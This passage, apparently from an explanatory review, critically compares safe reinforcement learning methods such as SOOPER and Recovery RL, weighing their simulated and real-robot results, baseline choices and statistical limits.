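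For five simulated tasks, the group trained the prior policy in an environment with altered physics, then let each method learn in the correct one. SOOPER kept its largest recorded cost within the limit on all five. On each task, it improved on the prior policy at least as much as any baseline that also stayed within the limit. It also met the constraint on a task where the agent had to swing up a pole using only camera images.

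In another experiment, the prior policy came from 2 million recorded transitions of Safety Gym's Point Goal. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and earned more reward than all the baselines. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to drive around three tyres to a target, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and met the constraint throughout learning.

These results show that a fallback policy can keep training safe when the fallback is good from the start. They provide little evidence on whether a robot can learn a recovery policy from a few thousand examples of failure, which is what Recovery RL claims. The offline data in the Point Goal experiment is at least 100 times as large as any dataset that Thananjeyan's group used. The baselines also did not include Recovery RL. Because SOOPER starts from a safe policy, a fair comparison would have to give Recovery RL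 that same policy to use as its recovery policy.

The comparison of SOOPER with SAILR comes closest to testing two intervention methods against each other. It favours SOOPER, but Wendl's group designed SOOPER and chose the tasks. The difference could also come from the learned model, the cautious estimates or the rule for switching.

### Which gains hold up

The best-supported claim is that a recovery policy reduces violations compared with a learner that ignores safety. Thananjeyan's group found this on simulated tasks and on the robot, and TU-Recovery showed it with a different design. The main exception is Luo and Ma's result, in which the recovery policy had almost no time to act. The size of the reduction is less certain, because in the block-lifting tasks an unconstrained agent can gain reward by ending an episode early with an accident, which inflates its violation count.

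The claim that separate policies beat a single constrained policy is strongest on the four navigation and maze tasks. The model-free version also won on these tasks, so neither a learned model nor planning was needed. The experiments used ten runs, and all the baselines except the reward penalty and the unconstrained learner had the same offline data and kind of critic as Recovery RL. However, the baselines used a discount and threshold tuned for Recovery RL, and tuning these separately for the baselines might have narrowed the gap.

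Recovery RL also gets more from the offline data than a Lagrangian baseline does, even when both have the same data. Before the first online episode, Recovery RL trains both its critic and its recovery policy on the data. The Lagrangian baseline trains only its critic, so its policy still has to learn from that critic to avoid danger during online training. Some of Recovery RL's early advantage could therefore come from starting with a trained safety controller. This is a real benefit of the design, but a Lagrangian agent whose policy was also trained offline to lower the critic's risk estimate would be a stronger baseline.

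On block lifting, the evidence supports the narrower claim that Recovery RL with a learned planner, longer warning and pretraining beat baselines that had no planner. The model-free version, which resembles the baselines more closely, did much worse. With the moving obstacle, even the better version gave up some successes, so whether it was the best method there depends on how serious a collision is.

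The claim that Recovery RL is 2 to 20 times as efficient shouldn't be used to predict how much safer another robot will be, because it depends on the choice of ratio, the tasks and which baseline came second on each task. The upper end also fell from 80 to 20 between versions of the paper, although Recovery RL's simulated runs apparently stayed the same. The lower end stayed at 2, but that could represent a single avoided accident.

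The robot results are encouraging because Recovery RL was safer and more successful than both baselines on two different tasks. But with three runs per method, the p-value for one task can't be lower than 0.05, even if every Recovery RL run beat every baseline run. The robot experiments also left out SQRL, the reward penalty and the other constrained baselines. SQRL would be the most useful addition because it uses the same critic to reject dangerous actions but has no recovery policy, so the comparison would show whether the recovery policy itself made the robot safer.
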